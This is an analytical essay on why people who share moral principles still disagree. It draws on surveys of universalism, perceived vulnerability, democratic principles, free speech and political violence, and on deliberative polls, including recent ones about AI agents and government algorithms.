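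Two people who argue about "redistribution" might agree completely about helping poor people in their own town. Stating whom each wants to help would show them where they disagree, which would be useful if they were on the town council. It would help much less in a national election, where they would still disagree about helping strangers hundreds of miles away.

Enke and colleagues explain this pattern by how differently people treat strangers and members of their own groups. To measure this difference, they ask people to split $100 between, for example, a relative and a random person from the same country. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene argue in *How to properly measure moral universalism* that such questions can mislead when the recipients are a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world. A person might give more to the compatriot just to make both recipients equally well off, for instance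 because a dollar buys less at home. This criticism doesn't affect the finding about local policies, which compares people by whether they place themselves on the left or the right.

The link between politics and the moral circle also varies between countries. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, put similar questions to about 64,000 people in 60 countries. In rich Western countries, people who treated strangers and members of their own groups more equally tended to hold more left-wing views. The link was half as strong in other rich countries, such as Japan and South Korea, and this measure explained very little about people's politics in poorer countries.

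### Who can be harmed

People who care equally about preventing harm may disagree about who is likely to suffer it. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes studies of this by the psychologists Jake Womick, Emily Kubin, Kurt Gray and others. In one, 932 people rated how vulnerable various people and things are to harm. Liberals gave higher ratings to the environment and to marginalised groups, while conservatives gave higher ratings to powerful people, such as police officers, and to the divine. The researchers found the same pattern among 1,832 religious Americans.

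Womick emphasises that the political extremes ranked the groups in much the same order. Both thought transgender people and immigrants were more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs, but the far left saw a huge difference and the far right a small one. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) says that conservatives see all these groups as equally vulnerable, which doesn't fit the shared ranking.

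In one study, 400 people judged six scenarios, including students burning an American flag and officials detaining illegal immigrants at the border. Their ratings of the flag's or the immigrants' vulnerability predicted their judgements better than their politics did. In another study, vulnerability ratings helped explain 484 people's positions on eight political issues even after the researchers had accounted for moral foundations. The ratings also predicted which charities 186 people chose when real money was at stake.

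Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, concludes that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". If she is right, many value disputes are really disputes about who needs protection, but there are several reasons to be cautious about her conclusion.

People may decide what they think of an issue first and then describe the victims accordingly. Someone who opposes abortion, for example, has a reason to call a fetus vulnerable. To test whether perceived vulnerability changes judgements, the researchers had 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refuses to give money to a homeless person. People judged the refusal less harshly if they had first written about how the executive might be vulnerable, and more harshly if they had written about the homeless person's vulnerability.

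This shows that vulnerability can affect judgements, though the writing task may also have made people sympathise with whomever they wrote about. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* reports a similar effect in five experiments, in which people gave more support to whichever party a story presented as the victim. These results don't show that liberals and conservatives would agree if they discussed vulnerability together, since each side could just as easily persuade its own supporters that they are the real victims.

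"Vulnerable" also covers both questions that evidence can settle, such as how often people attack police officers, and questions it can't, such as whether burning a flag harms the flag or whether anyone can harm God. People who disagree about the flag or God have a boundary dispute about what the norm against harm protects. The ratings also included "mistreatment", and deciding what counts as mistreating someone already requires a view about how people should treat them.

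Finally, people can agree about who is in need and still disagree about what to do. In *Settlement deservingness perceptions of climate change, economic, and political migrant groups*, American liberals and conservatives saw economic and political migrants as equally needy, but liberals thought the migrants had less control over their situation and would contribute more to the country's wealth. Political ideology accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much people expected migrants to contribute. Some of this disagreement is about facts.

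### When a value covers only one's own side

Suppose Ruth, a liberal, and Tom, a conservative, each apply a value mainly to their own side. Depending on the value, they may share it and have no remaining dispute, or they may still disagree about every case that matters.

Ruth and Tom both respect authority. In *Who's More Obedient, Left or Right?*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams interprets Frimer's results as showing that everyone defers to authorities they consider legitimate and resists the others. So if Tom accuses Ruth of having no respect for authority, he is probably wrong, and she can show him by naming the authorities she respects.

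Correcting such mistakes is useful because people exaggerate how much their opponents' values differ from their own. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) reports a study in which 2,212 Americans filled in parts of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, sometimes as themselves and sometimes as a typical liberal or conservative. When people answered for themselves, liberals scored 0.57 points higher than conservatives on how relevant harm is to right and wrong. When they answered as a typical liberal or conservative, the gap was 1.31 points. Someone who sees a conservative oppose aid to foreigners might easily conclude that conservatives don't care about suffering, when many of them do care but give priority to people closer to home.

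But suppose the police order a crowd of protesters to disperse and the organisers ask it to stay. Ruth and Tom both think people should obey legitimate authorities but disagree about whether this order is legitimate. Tom might say that the police act under laws made by an elected government, and Ruth might say that they lose their authority when they break up a peaceful protest. This is a boundary dispute, like the one over abortion. Each side can give reasons for its boundary, and the crowd can't work out what to do from the shared norm alone.

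Loyalty is more complicated, because people normally owe it to their own groups. Tom can be loyal to his political party and accept that Ruth should be loyal to hers. If both believe that everyone should be loyal to their own side, they agree about loyalty, even though they want different parties to win.

Some people who value loyalty might believe that everyone should be loyal to the side they themselves support. Suppose one politician leaves the Republicans for the Democrats and another does the reverse. If Tom condemns only the first and Ruth only the second, they disagree about both politicians. If both believed that each person should be loyal to their own party, they would condemn both politicians equally. In Voelkel and Brandt's first experiment, the gap between liberals and conservatives on loyalty reversed depending on which group the items named. This suggests that some people do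 want everyone to be loyal to the side they support, though the items may have measured only how much participants liked each group.

Fairness is different again, since hardly anyone would openly accept a partisan version of it. Tom would not endorse a rule that professors should grade only Republican students fairly. In an article for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Voelkel and Brandt write that someone who holds equality as a principle should want it for everyone, "even aliens". If Ruth is angrier when a professor marks down a liberal and Tom is angrier when the victim is a conservative, they disagree about both students, and describing the cases in more detail could widen the disagreement. Both are failing to apply a norm they accept, and since neither would defend limiting it to their own side, this isn't a boundary dispute either.

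That makes the disagreement easier to resolve in one way. If someone asked Tom about the liberal student and the conservative student together, he might notice that he was inconsistent and change his mind. Voelkel and Brandt's participants didn't have this chance, because each read about only one group. The psychologists considered having the same people judge several groups, but worried that pressure to be consistent would bias the answers. That same pressure would help Ruth and Tom resolve their disagreement.

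None of these studies tested whether it works. The review *Tribalism is Human Nature* calls bias towards one's own side "nearly ineradicable" and cites a meta-analysis that found similar amounts of it among liberals and conservatives. Even if Ruth and Tom agree that professors should grade everyone by the same standard, they may still argue about whether this professor did.

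## Shared principles that divide people when applied

Around 1960, 42% of voters surveyed in Tallahassee, Florida, said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Almost all the voters in the same survey agreed that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support for their opinions. They shared a principle but disagreed about who could rely on it, unlike the people in the research on moral foundations, who disagreed about principles but agreed about concrete wrongs.

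### Democratic principles in two cities

Many political theorists of the time believed that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic principles. To test this for *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960), Prothro and Grigg interviewed 1% of the registered voters in Tallahassee and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Both are university towns, so the samples had an unusually large share of highly educated people.

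Between 94.7% and 98.0% of the voters agreed with each of five general statements, such as "Democracy is the best form of government". The interviewers also presented ten statements that applied these principles to particular situations. For each of the ten, fewer than 90% gave the democratic answer. The table pairs some of the general statements with their applications.

| General statement | Application | Answers |
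|---|---|---|
| Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy | Only taxpayers should vote in city referendums on tax-supported projects | 75.8% of highly educated voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee took this side |
| Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy | A medical association may try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Most voters in both cities rejected this |
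| Public officials should be chosen by majority vote | People should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | Most voters in both cities agreed |
| The minority should be free to criticise majority decisions | An admitted Communist should be allowed to make a speech favouring Communism | Most voters rejected this in Tallahassee, but not in Ann Arbor |
| People in the minority should be free to try to win majority support | A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | 42.0% in Tallahassee agreed |

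Age, sex and party made almost no difference to the answers. Education made the most difference, but even highly educated voters were closer to an even split than to unanimity on half of the ten statements.

The result for taxpayers shows that voters can agree with each other without supporting the principle. If a share p of voters gives one answer and the rest give the other, the chance that two randomly chosen voters agree is p² + (1 − p)². When 98% accept a general statement, that chance is 96%. When 42% would bar a Black candidate, it is 51%. But among highly educated voters in Tallahassee, it is 70% for the taxpayers' referendum, because most of them gave the same answer, rejecting equal voting.

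Prothro and Grigg thought these voters were inconsistent. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then people who pay no tax should have a vote, because they are citizens. The argument is valid only if the principle has no exceptions. Someone who holds it "generally", in Richardson's sense, can make an exception for some referendums without contradicting themselves. But a consistent exception can still be a bad one, and it is hard to think of any purpose for minority rights that would justify denying them to Black candidates.

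People's answers may also exaggerate what they would do. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents made no effort to stop him.

The political scientist Herbert McClosky reported a similar pattern in 1964, using national surveys from the 1950s. According to the lecture slides *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, he compared politically active people with the general public and treated 75% agreement as consensus. Both groups overwhelmingly supported abstract democratic principles but supported specific applications of them much less. Politically active people widely accepted the "rules of the game", such as fair procedures, but the general public did not reach consensus even on those.

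Support for democracy itself may no longer be nearly unanimous. Axios' *Poll* (2025) describes a survey of more than 20,000 American adults by Gallup and the Kettering Foundation. Only 52% of the least financially secure people agreed that democracy is the best form of government, compared with 76% of those living comfortably. In the first group 14% disagreed, and in the second 8% did. The rest chose a neutral answer, so the figures are hard to compare with those from 1960.

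### Free speech in general and for particular speakers

In June 2024, Geer and Mchangama asked 1,000 Americans questions from a 1939 poll (*Americans Love Free Speech, Survey Finds*). In both years, the vast majority said democracy requires freedom of speech, but only about half said anybody should be allowed to speak on any subject at any time. Time reported a comparable result from an early poll by the National Opinion Research Center, in which 32% said that even in peacetime they opposed letting people say anything they want in a public speech.

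The question about "anybody" and "any subject" states the principle without exceptions, much like Richardson's "absolute counterpart" of a norm. Geer and Mchangama present it as the more concrete question, but it doesn't describe a case. The poll therefore shows that about half of Americans think free speech has exceptions, and they might still agree on the exceptions.

Questions about particular speakers suggest that they don't. The Argument's *16 thoughts on our free-speech poll* reports how many registered voters would let various people speak on a college campus:

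| Speaker | Would allow |
|---|---|
| An opponent of same-sex marriage | 60% |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli politician | 53% |
| A Palestinian activist who calls for the abolition of Israel | 41% |
| A white supremacist | 26% |

Only 17% would allow everyone on the poll's full list. The youngest voters preferred the activist to Netanyahu, by 50% to 40%.

The white supremacist gets the least support, yet voters agree more about him than about Netanyahu, because 70% of Trump voters and 77% of Harris voters would keep him out. One of the magazine's writers suspects that the two sides would disagree about who counts as a white supremacist. If so, their agreement might disappear once a college invited a specific person.

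### Political violence, where detail brings people together

General questions about political violence have made Americans look much more divided than they are about particular acts. One standard question, devised by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, asks how far people feel it is justified for their own party to use violence to advance its goals. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 18.5% support across the published estimates based on this question, compared with 2.9% in the paper's own experiments.

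In their first experiment, about 1,000 Democrats and Republicans read a news story about a driver who attacked a group of people with his car. In two more, about 2,900 people in total read about a murder. The researchers asked whether the attacker was justified and whether he should face criminal charges. They also asked which state the attack had happened in, and treated anyone who got this wrong as inattentive.

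Inattention explains part of the gap between the two medians. The standard question had five possible answers, and researchers counted four of them as support for violence, so someone answering at random had an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter. If 31% of people answered at random and nobody really supported violence, the survey would still show almost 25% support.

But the wording mattered even when people paid attention. In the two murder experiments, 26% and 19% of attentive respondents supported partisan violence when asked about it in general terms, but only 4.4% and 5.9% said that the politically motivated murder was justified. Across all three experiments, between 93% and 99% of attentive respondents wanted the political attacker charged.

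Murder is an extreme example, though. Someone who thinks violence is sometimes justified may be thinking of a revolt against a dictator and can condemn a shooting in Iowa without contradiction. In their published reply, Kalmoe and Mason also argue that both teams' results link violent views to partisan politics, not only to aggressive personalities.

Better evidence comes from asking people what they had in mind, which the moral foundations studies did not do. Kennedy (2025), in *Comment*, used an AI interviewer to ask people why they had given their answers. About 33% of Democrats agreed that "use of force is justified to remove President Trump from office". More than 57% of those who agreed described something like forcing him out through rules or laws, and others imagined a future coup. Only about 8% of Democrats supported violence under current conditions.

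Republicans' answers were similarly misleading. Although 29% agreed that using the military to stop protests against Trump's agenda was justified, nearly all of them pictured the National Guard controlling riots. Only about 2.6% of Republicans supported using the military against nonviolent protests. Almost 15% of respondents said citizens could sometimes be justified in resorting to violence, but many were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance.

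A Democrat who says yes because she is thinking of impeachment and one who says no because he is thinking of assassination are taking the question to cover different acts, and may not disagree at all. But the interviews may have changed some opinions as well as clarifying them. IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Kennedy's institute at Ohio State University, notes that answers became more polarised after the clarification.

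Other surveys find broad opposition to specific acts. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, 1.7% of Americans supported murder for political reasons and 3% supported assault. Support was higher for nonviolent violations of democratic norms: 8.4% for reducing the number of polling stations in areas the other party dominates, 12.2% for ignoring court decisions that favour the other party, and 18.5% for censoring partisan media. Intimidation seems to divide people more than physical harm does. Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence many more support intimidation* reports that nearly 20% supported sharing the location of the politician they most disliked.

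People seem to agree less when a survey describes the goal of the violence instead of the act. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that 26.2% of respondents in 2024 thought violence was usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political objectives. That figure is partly a result of asking 17 times. If answers were independent, 1.8% support for each objective would produce it. Real answers are surely related, so support for some objectives must be higher. Respondents also had to imagine the violence for themselves, and some may have pictured a scuffle and others a war.

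### Why people divide over a principle they share

Suppose Ruth and Tom both believe in free speech, but Ruth would have let a Communist give a speech in Tallahassee in 1960 and Tom would not. Tom might think national security matters more in this case. Prothro and Grigg similarly infer that voters who refused to let Communists speak were reacting against Communism, not free speech. Voters who wanted only taxpayers to decide on tax-supported projects may also have had another principle in mind, such as that people who pay for something should control it.

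Alternatively, Tom might expect the speech to start a riot, while Ruth expects a bored audience. Americans still disagree about such factual questions. PRRI (2026), a research institute, found that 76% of Democrats but only 51% of Republicans believe that public displays of hate symbols contribute a lot to violence. Two people equally opposed to violence and equally committed to free speech could therefore disagree about banning the symbols.

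Tom might instead think that free speech protects only people who would allow it to others, which would exclude a Communist who wants a one-party state. He and Ruth would then have a boundary dispute, which could continue even if they agreed completely about what the speaker believes and what the speech would lead to.

One way to separate these causes is to change the assumed facts and see whether people's judgments change. Wainryb (1991), in *Understanding Differences in Moral Judgments*, had participants judge an act, then judge it again under different factual assumptions. For example, someone who accepts spanking because it teaches children to behave might be asked to suppose that it teaches them nothing. Participants tended to revise their judgments to fit the new assumptions, which is difficult to explain if people always judge by intuition first and use the facts only to justify themselves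 afterwards.

It doesn't follow that most real disputes are factual. An experimenter can ask Tom to suppose that the audience will be bored, but outside the experiment he may still expect a riot. Evidence also can't settle some "factual" assumptions. Wainryb's collaborator, the psychologist Elliot Turiel, has explained disagreement about abortion partly by people's different assumptions about when life begins. But someone who changes their verdict after supposing that a fetus is a person has done more than correct a fact, because they have extended the norm against killing to cover the fetus.

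People can also interpret the same situation differently without disagreeing about any simple fact. Nisan and Koriat (1989) describe an earlier study in which Israeli children divided rewards with a partner. City children gave more to whoever had produced more, while children from kibbutzim, communities where equality is a central norm, tended to divide the rewards equally. The children's explanations suggested that they shared moral principles but understood the situation differently. It isn't clear that any single fact would have led them to agree, since each group had learned from its community what kind of situation this was.

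Suppose Tom would still refuse to let the Communist speak even if the speech won over only two or three people and caused no trouble. Ruth could help to separate a boundary dispute from a clash of priorities by asking him whether the speaker has lost anything that free speech entitled him to. If Tom says yes, but that even a small risk to security matters more, they differ on priority. If he says that free speech never covered people like this, they differ on the boundary. Prothro and Grigg recorded only whether voters agreed with each statement, so their percentages cannot show how much of the division came from each kind of disagreement.

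### When detail raises or lowers agreement

Whether the general question makes people choose between principles seems to matter a lot. Almost everyone can say yes to "Do you support free speech?" because it mentions nothing they would have to give up. A question about a white supremacist on campus adds a tradeoff. The slides *Measurement and Theory of Democratic Attitudes* similarly argue that democracy is so popular everywhere that saying you support it is almost meaningless.

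Blumenau and Lauderdale's abstract questions made people choose between principles, so liberals and conservatives could not endorse all of them. In the concrete cases, however, people could condemn a cheat without ranking loyalty against fairness. If Prothro and Grigg had made voters choose between majority rule and minority rights, they might have found plenty of disagreement without asking about Communists.

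The choice of cases matters at least as much. Blumenau and Lauderdale's respondents mainly judged acts that neither party defends, whereas Communists and Black candidates were among the most divisive examples available in 1960. In *Conceptualizing and measuring support for democracy*, Claassen (2024) found that political events and actors also tended to influence answers to the questions least connected with general support for liberal democracy.

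The cases people had in mind beforehand probably explain much of the rest. Kennedy's respondents had imagined different uses of force, and many would have agreed once someone named a specific one. People who say they support free speech may be imagining speakers they like, or nobody in particular. A named speaker is then the first hard case they have considered, and they can disagree about it.

Even a question about a particular speaker can be ambiguous. A reader of The Argument objected that the "abolition of Israel" might mean expelling Jewish people from the country or giving Palestinians an equal vote. Some of the voters who disagreed about the activist may have been picturing different activists. If most of them would admit an activist who wants equal votes and turn away one who wants expulsions, they would mostly agree once the question described the speaker more fully.

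## What deliberative polls show about divided opinion

Someone answering a survey about campus speakers has perhaps half a minute to think and cannot ask anyone what "the abolition of Israel" means. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which gives people much more time. Members of a representative sample answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues with one another and with experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. If people often disagree because they have different situations in mind, discussion should reveal this and bring their answers closer together. Their answers often do move closer, but the poll usually doesn't record why.

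### How a deliberative poll works

America in One Room took place at a hotel in Dallas in September 2019, just before the presidential primaries. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that the organisers began with an ordinary survey of registered voters from across the country. The voters rated 47 proposals on immigration, the environment, the economy, health care and foreign policy, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing, checked by experts from opposing sides, with the best arguments for and against each proposal.

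From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, the participants alternated between small-group discussions and expert panels, each lasting 90 minutes. They discussed an issue in groups of about 13, with a moderator who raised arguments from both sides and gave no opinions. At the panels, they put questions their groups had agreed on to experts who disagreed with each other. Just before leaving, they filled in the questionnaire again. Of the 526 voters who came, 523 completed everything. A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered the questions at about the same times.

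Participants in a deliberative poll answer the final questionnaire confidentially. They are not asked to agree, and there is no vote or show of hands, so people who remain unconvinced have no reason to go along with the group. Any consensus will still appear in the answers, which makes the method well suited to finding out whether disagreements dissolve. A citizens' jury, by contrast, brings together a couple of dozen people who try to settle on a joint recommendation. When a group has to produce a verdict, it is hard to tell who changed their mind and who agreed just to finish.

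The design is also meant to prevent discussion from making people more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this tends to happen when like-minded people talk, because they hear mostly one side's arguments and adjust their views to match their friends'. In Dallas, the organisers assigned people to groups at random, so most groups contained both Democrats and Republicans.

### How far the parties moved

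Fishkin and his colleagues looked most closely at proposals that divided the parties sharply. They counted a proposal as a case of extreme partisan polarization if it met two conditions before the weekend. First, at least 15% of each party had to give the strongest possible answer, Democrats at one end of the scale and Republicans at the other. Second, most members of each party who took a position had to be on the same side as their party's extreme. Of the 47 proposals, 26 qualified.

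The two parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 items, by the article's count. On 19, either the change was statistically significant or the parties ended up on the same side of the midpoint. Twenty changes were significant relative to the control group.

These counts don't measure how much disagreement remained. The table shows the average gap between the parties across the polarized proposals in each area, calculated from the ratings that Fishkin and colleagues published.

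| Area | Proposals | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

So about three-quarters of the gap remained after a weekend of unusually good discussion. Narrowing it by a quarter is still impressive in such a short time, and the control group hardly changed.

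People who started at 0 or 10 also moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, because anyone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, and careless first answers would produce the same pattern. But the control group would also include careless people, and the participants at the extremes moved significantly more than those in the control group.

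The parties usually moved closer without meeting in the middle. On a proposal to let fewer refugees settle in the United States, Republican support fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The gap shrank because both parties moved against the proposal and Republicans moved further. Support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child also fell in both parties, from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans.

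The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not been so polarized. One likely reason is that they had less distance to close, but the poll does not show that discussion brings people together on everything.

### Comparing proposals by what they cover

If stating the scope dissolves disagreement, proposals about a clearly described group should bring the parties together more than sweeping ones. The Dallas questionnaire included two proposals well suited to checking this. One would continue DACA, the programme that protects people whose parents brought them to the country illegally as children. The other would force undocumented immigrants in general to return to their home countries before applying to come back legally.

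| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue DACA | 8.7 to 9.3 | 4.6 to 6.1 | 4.1 to 3.1 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return first | 3.3 to 2.4 | 7.9 to 5.3 | 4.7 to 2.9 |
| More visas for low-skilled workers in industries that need them | 7.3 to 8.2 | 4.5 to 6.4 | 2.8 to 1.8 |
| A Green New Deal of major investments in infrastructure and renewable energy | 8.1 to 7.9 | 3.5 to 3.0 | 4.6 to 5.0 |
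| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.4 to 6.5 | 4.6 to 4.6 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| A federal minimum wage of $15 an hour | 8.3 to 6.3 | 3.3 to 2.6 | 5.1 to 3.8 |

Republican support for DACA rose from 36% to 61%, and Democratic support from 89% to 95%. If we group together everyone who didn't support the programme, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican and a randomly chosen Democrat agreed about it rose from 39% to 60%. But the gap closed even more on the general proposal to make people return first. Republican support for it fell from 79% to 40%.

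The two Republican figures also suggest that some people had an unstated exception in mind. Before the weekend, support for the two proposals added up to 115%, so at least 15% of Republicans supported both. Read literally, the general proposal would send away the people DACA protects. These Republicans may have taken "undocumented immigrants" to mean adults who chose to cross the border, or they may not have noticed the clash. By Sunday the figures added up to 101%, so the overlap could have been as small as 1%, though it could also have been much larger.

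The other rows don't fit a simple rule either. The gap widened slightly on the Green New Deal, which is vague enough for people to picture quite different programmes, but it also widened slightly on capital gains, where the proposal was precise, so the two results don't support the idea that clear scope helps. Neither change was statistically significant. The proposals also differ in too many other ways, including cost and how often politicians had fought over them, for a comparison to isolate the effect of scope.

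The minimum wage results give the clearest sign that scope affected opinion. Democratic support fell from 82% to 59%, and Fishkin and colleagues report that some of the Democrats who moved away from such proposals were reacting to participants from other regions, who objected to a single national policy that ignored local differences. A Democrat from Seattle who came to Dallas supporting $15 might have been picturing Seattle rents. After listening to someone from rural Mississippi, she could still support $15 at home but doubt that it should apply everywhere. Her rating would fall, though she would have changed her mind only about where the policy should apply. But Democrats also worried about the national debt, which has nothing to do with scope, and the ratings don't separate the two concerns.

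A narrower gap between parties can also hide new disagreement within one of them. Before the weekend, two randomly chosen Republicans had a 67% chance of agreeing on whether to make immigrants return first. Afterwards, the chance was 52%, close to even. The party's average had moved towards the Democrats because Republicans had become more divided.

### What a rating cannot reveal

Suppose Tom, a Republican, rated the return proposal 8 on Thursday and 5 on Sunday. He may have come to think that keeping families together matters more than enforcing immigration law. He may instead have learned how long people wait for permission to come back. Perhaps a woman in his group talked about her undocumented brother-in-law, and Tom felt sorry for the man. Or perhaps Tom had been picturing people who crossed the border last month, and the discussion turned to people who had lived in Texas for twenty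 years. The questionnaire would record the same three-point drop in each case.

Some evidence suggests that sympathy mattered. The sample contained only registered voters, so nobody in it was undocumented, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Fishkin and his colleagues observe that opinion became markedly more sympathetic to immigrants, even though the briefings were balanced. Participants also warmed to the opposing party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's barely changed.

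Facts alone probably don't explain the results. In earlier deliberative polls that tested the parts of the method separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. However, discussion may make people read a briefing properly, so learning could still be an important part of the change.

Ratings of a single proposal also don't measure agreement among people who still favour different answers. For example, people may accept each other's values as legitimate, which is called meta-consensus. They may also have single-peaked preferences, meaning that they all arrange the options along the same line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

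A better questionnaire could distinguish the explanations for Tom's change of mind. Before and after the discussion, it would ask participants to do the following:

1. Rate the general proposal, as they did in Dallas.
2. Describe in their own words the people they were thinking of.
3. Decide what should happen to each of several fully described people. One might be a nurse who arrived at the age of three, another a builder who arrived last year at thirty, and a third a man who overstayed a visa and has a conviction for burglary.
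4. Answer factual questions, such as how long the builder would probably wait abroad.
5. Decide the same cases again with the disputed facts stipulated, as Wainryb did in her experiments.
6. Rate how warmly they feel towards undocumented immigrants.
7. Decide a few cases from other areas that involve the same values, such as whether to jail a mother for benefit fraud.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers.

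| What changed for Tom | What his answers would look like |
|---|---|
| The people he had in mind | His general rating falls and his description changes, but he decides the nurse's and the builder's cases as he did before |
| His factual beliefs | His verdicts change along with his factual answers, but not where the question stipulates the facts |
| His sympathy | He feels warmer towards immigrants and his verdicts soften even with the facts fixed, but not in the fraud case |
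| His priorities | His verdicts soften even with the facts fixed, and he becomes more lenient in the fraud case too |

The last two would be the hardest to tell apart, because sympathy for one family may be how a person comes to care more about families in general. The researchers would also have to check whether the questionnaire itself changes people's answers. Someone who has just decided the nurse's case may lower their rating of the general proposal without discussing it with anyone. A control group that answered all the questions would show how often this happens. If it happened often, it would mean that describing the cases can produce some of the same changes in opinion as a weekend of deliberation in Dallas.

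With the cases, researchers could compare individuals as well as party averages. They could count how often a Republican and a Democrat who disagreed about the general proposal gave the same verdicts on all the described people before any discussion. That count would roughly measure how much of their dispute came from having different scopes in mind, at least for the people described.

### What was left ten months later

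In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same voters again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Area | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
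| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, where opinion had moved most, about 70% of the change had disappeared, compared with about 85% on the economy and foreign policy. The health care score stayed near its new level, but when the researchers compared participants with the control group, there appeared to be no lasting effect on policy opinions. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also largely faded. These averages cover all participants, so they don't show the gap between the parties, but people who began on the left and on the right both moved back towards their original positions.

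This counts a little against the idea that the weekend mainly cleared up misunderstandings about scope. People don't usually go back to misreading a proposal once someone has explained whom it covers, whereas sympathy for a stranger's brother-in-law can easily fade. But the July survey used the same short wording, and the participants had just lived through months of campaigning, so some may have gone back to picturing the people they first had in mind.

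Fishkin and colleagues don't think the reversal defeats the purpose of the poll, which is to find out what the public would recommend while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if a government wants advice on a decision it is about to make, but less reassuring for anyone who hopes one good conversation will bring two groups to lasting agreement on a rule.

More surprisingly, 59.5% of participants in October 2020 intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a lead of 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. The participants had been slightly more liberal and better educated from the start, which explains some of the difference. But when the researchers used the control group to predict votes from people's politics and background before the weekend, moderately liberal participants still favoured Biden more than predicted. The researchers attribute this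 to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. The weekend seems to have had a longer-lasting effect on how people took part in politics than on what they thought about immigration or taxes.

### Polls about AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has since run several deliberative polls about AI. Party loyalties matter less in these polls than they did in Dallas, and many participants start without firm opinions. The lab also varies the situation more deliberately from question to question, which makes the polls useful for studying scope.

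In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for example by booking a flight or paying a bill. Six companies took part, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalised anything. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the same results. Neither account gives percentages, so they don't establish how many people changed their views because of the safeguards.

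The condition about approval is a specification in Richardson's sense, because it adds a clause about how the agent acts. Someone who says that agents should stay away from people's money may be picturing one that pays bills unasked. If she is happy with an agent that fills in the payment and waits for her approval, she never objected to every financial use. But adding the clause doesn't settle her disagreement with a neighbour who wants his agent to pay without asking him, and a company that builds only the version that waits for approval has sided with her.

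Another survey suggests how common such neighbours are. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked more than a thousand people around the world about high-stakes tasks such as handling money or suggesting medical treatment. About eight in ten preferred a system that asks before acting, even if it is slower, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. The survey involved no deliberation, though its findings fed into the forum.

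The forum's participants also wanted agents to adapt to local customs, and preferred an agent that asks users about their norms to one that guesses them from location or language. So even people who expect norms to differ between cultures apparently don't want an agent to infer a person's values from their country.

Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises an older deliberative poll on specific uses of AI by governments. Participants considered algorithms that help decide where refugees should live, who should join a welfare-to-work programme and which prisoners should get parole. After learning about these cases, they were more supportive of using AI overall. In the free-speech surveys, by contrast, naming a speaker tended to reduce support. Parole is not an easy case, so the difference probably has something to do with what people learned about how the systems would work.

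Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law, which covered algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether an applicant would be a good employee or tenant. Because the poll covered work, health care and housing and sampled Colorado separately, researchers could in principle compare opinion by domain and by place. But with only 52 Coloradans, a difference of less than about 15 points between the state and the country could easily be chance.

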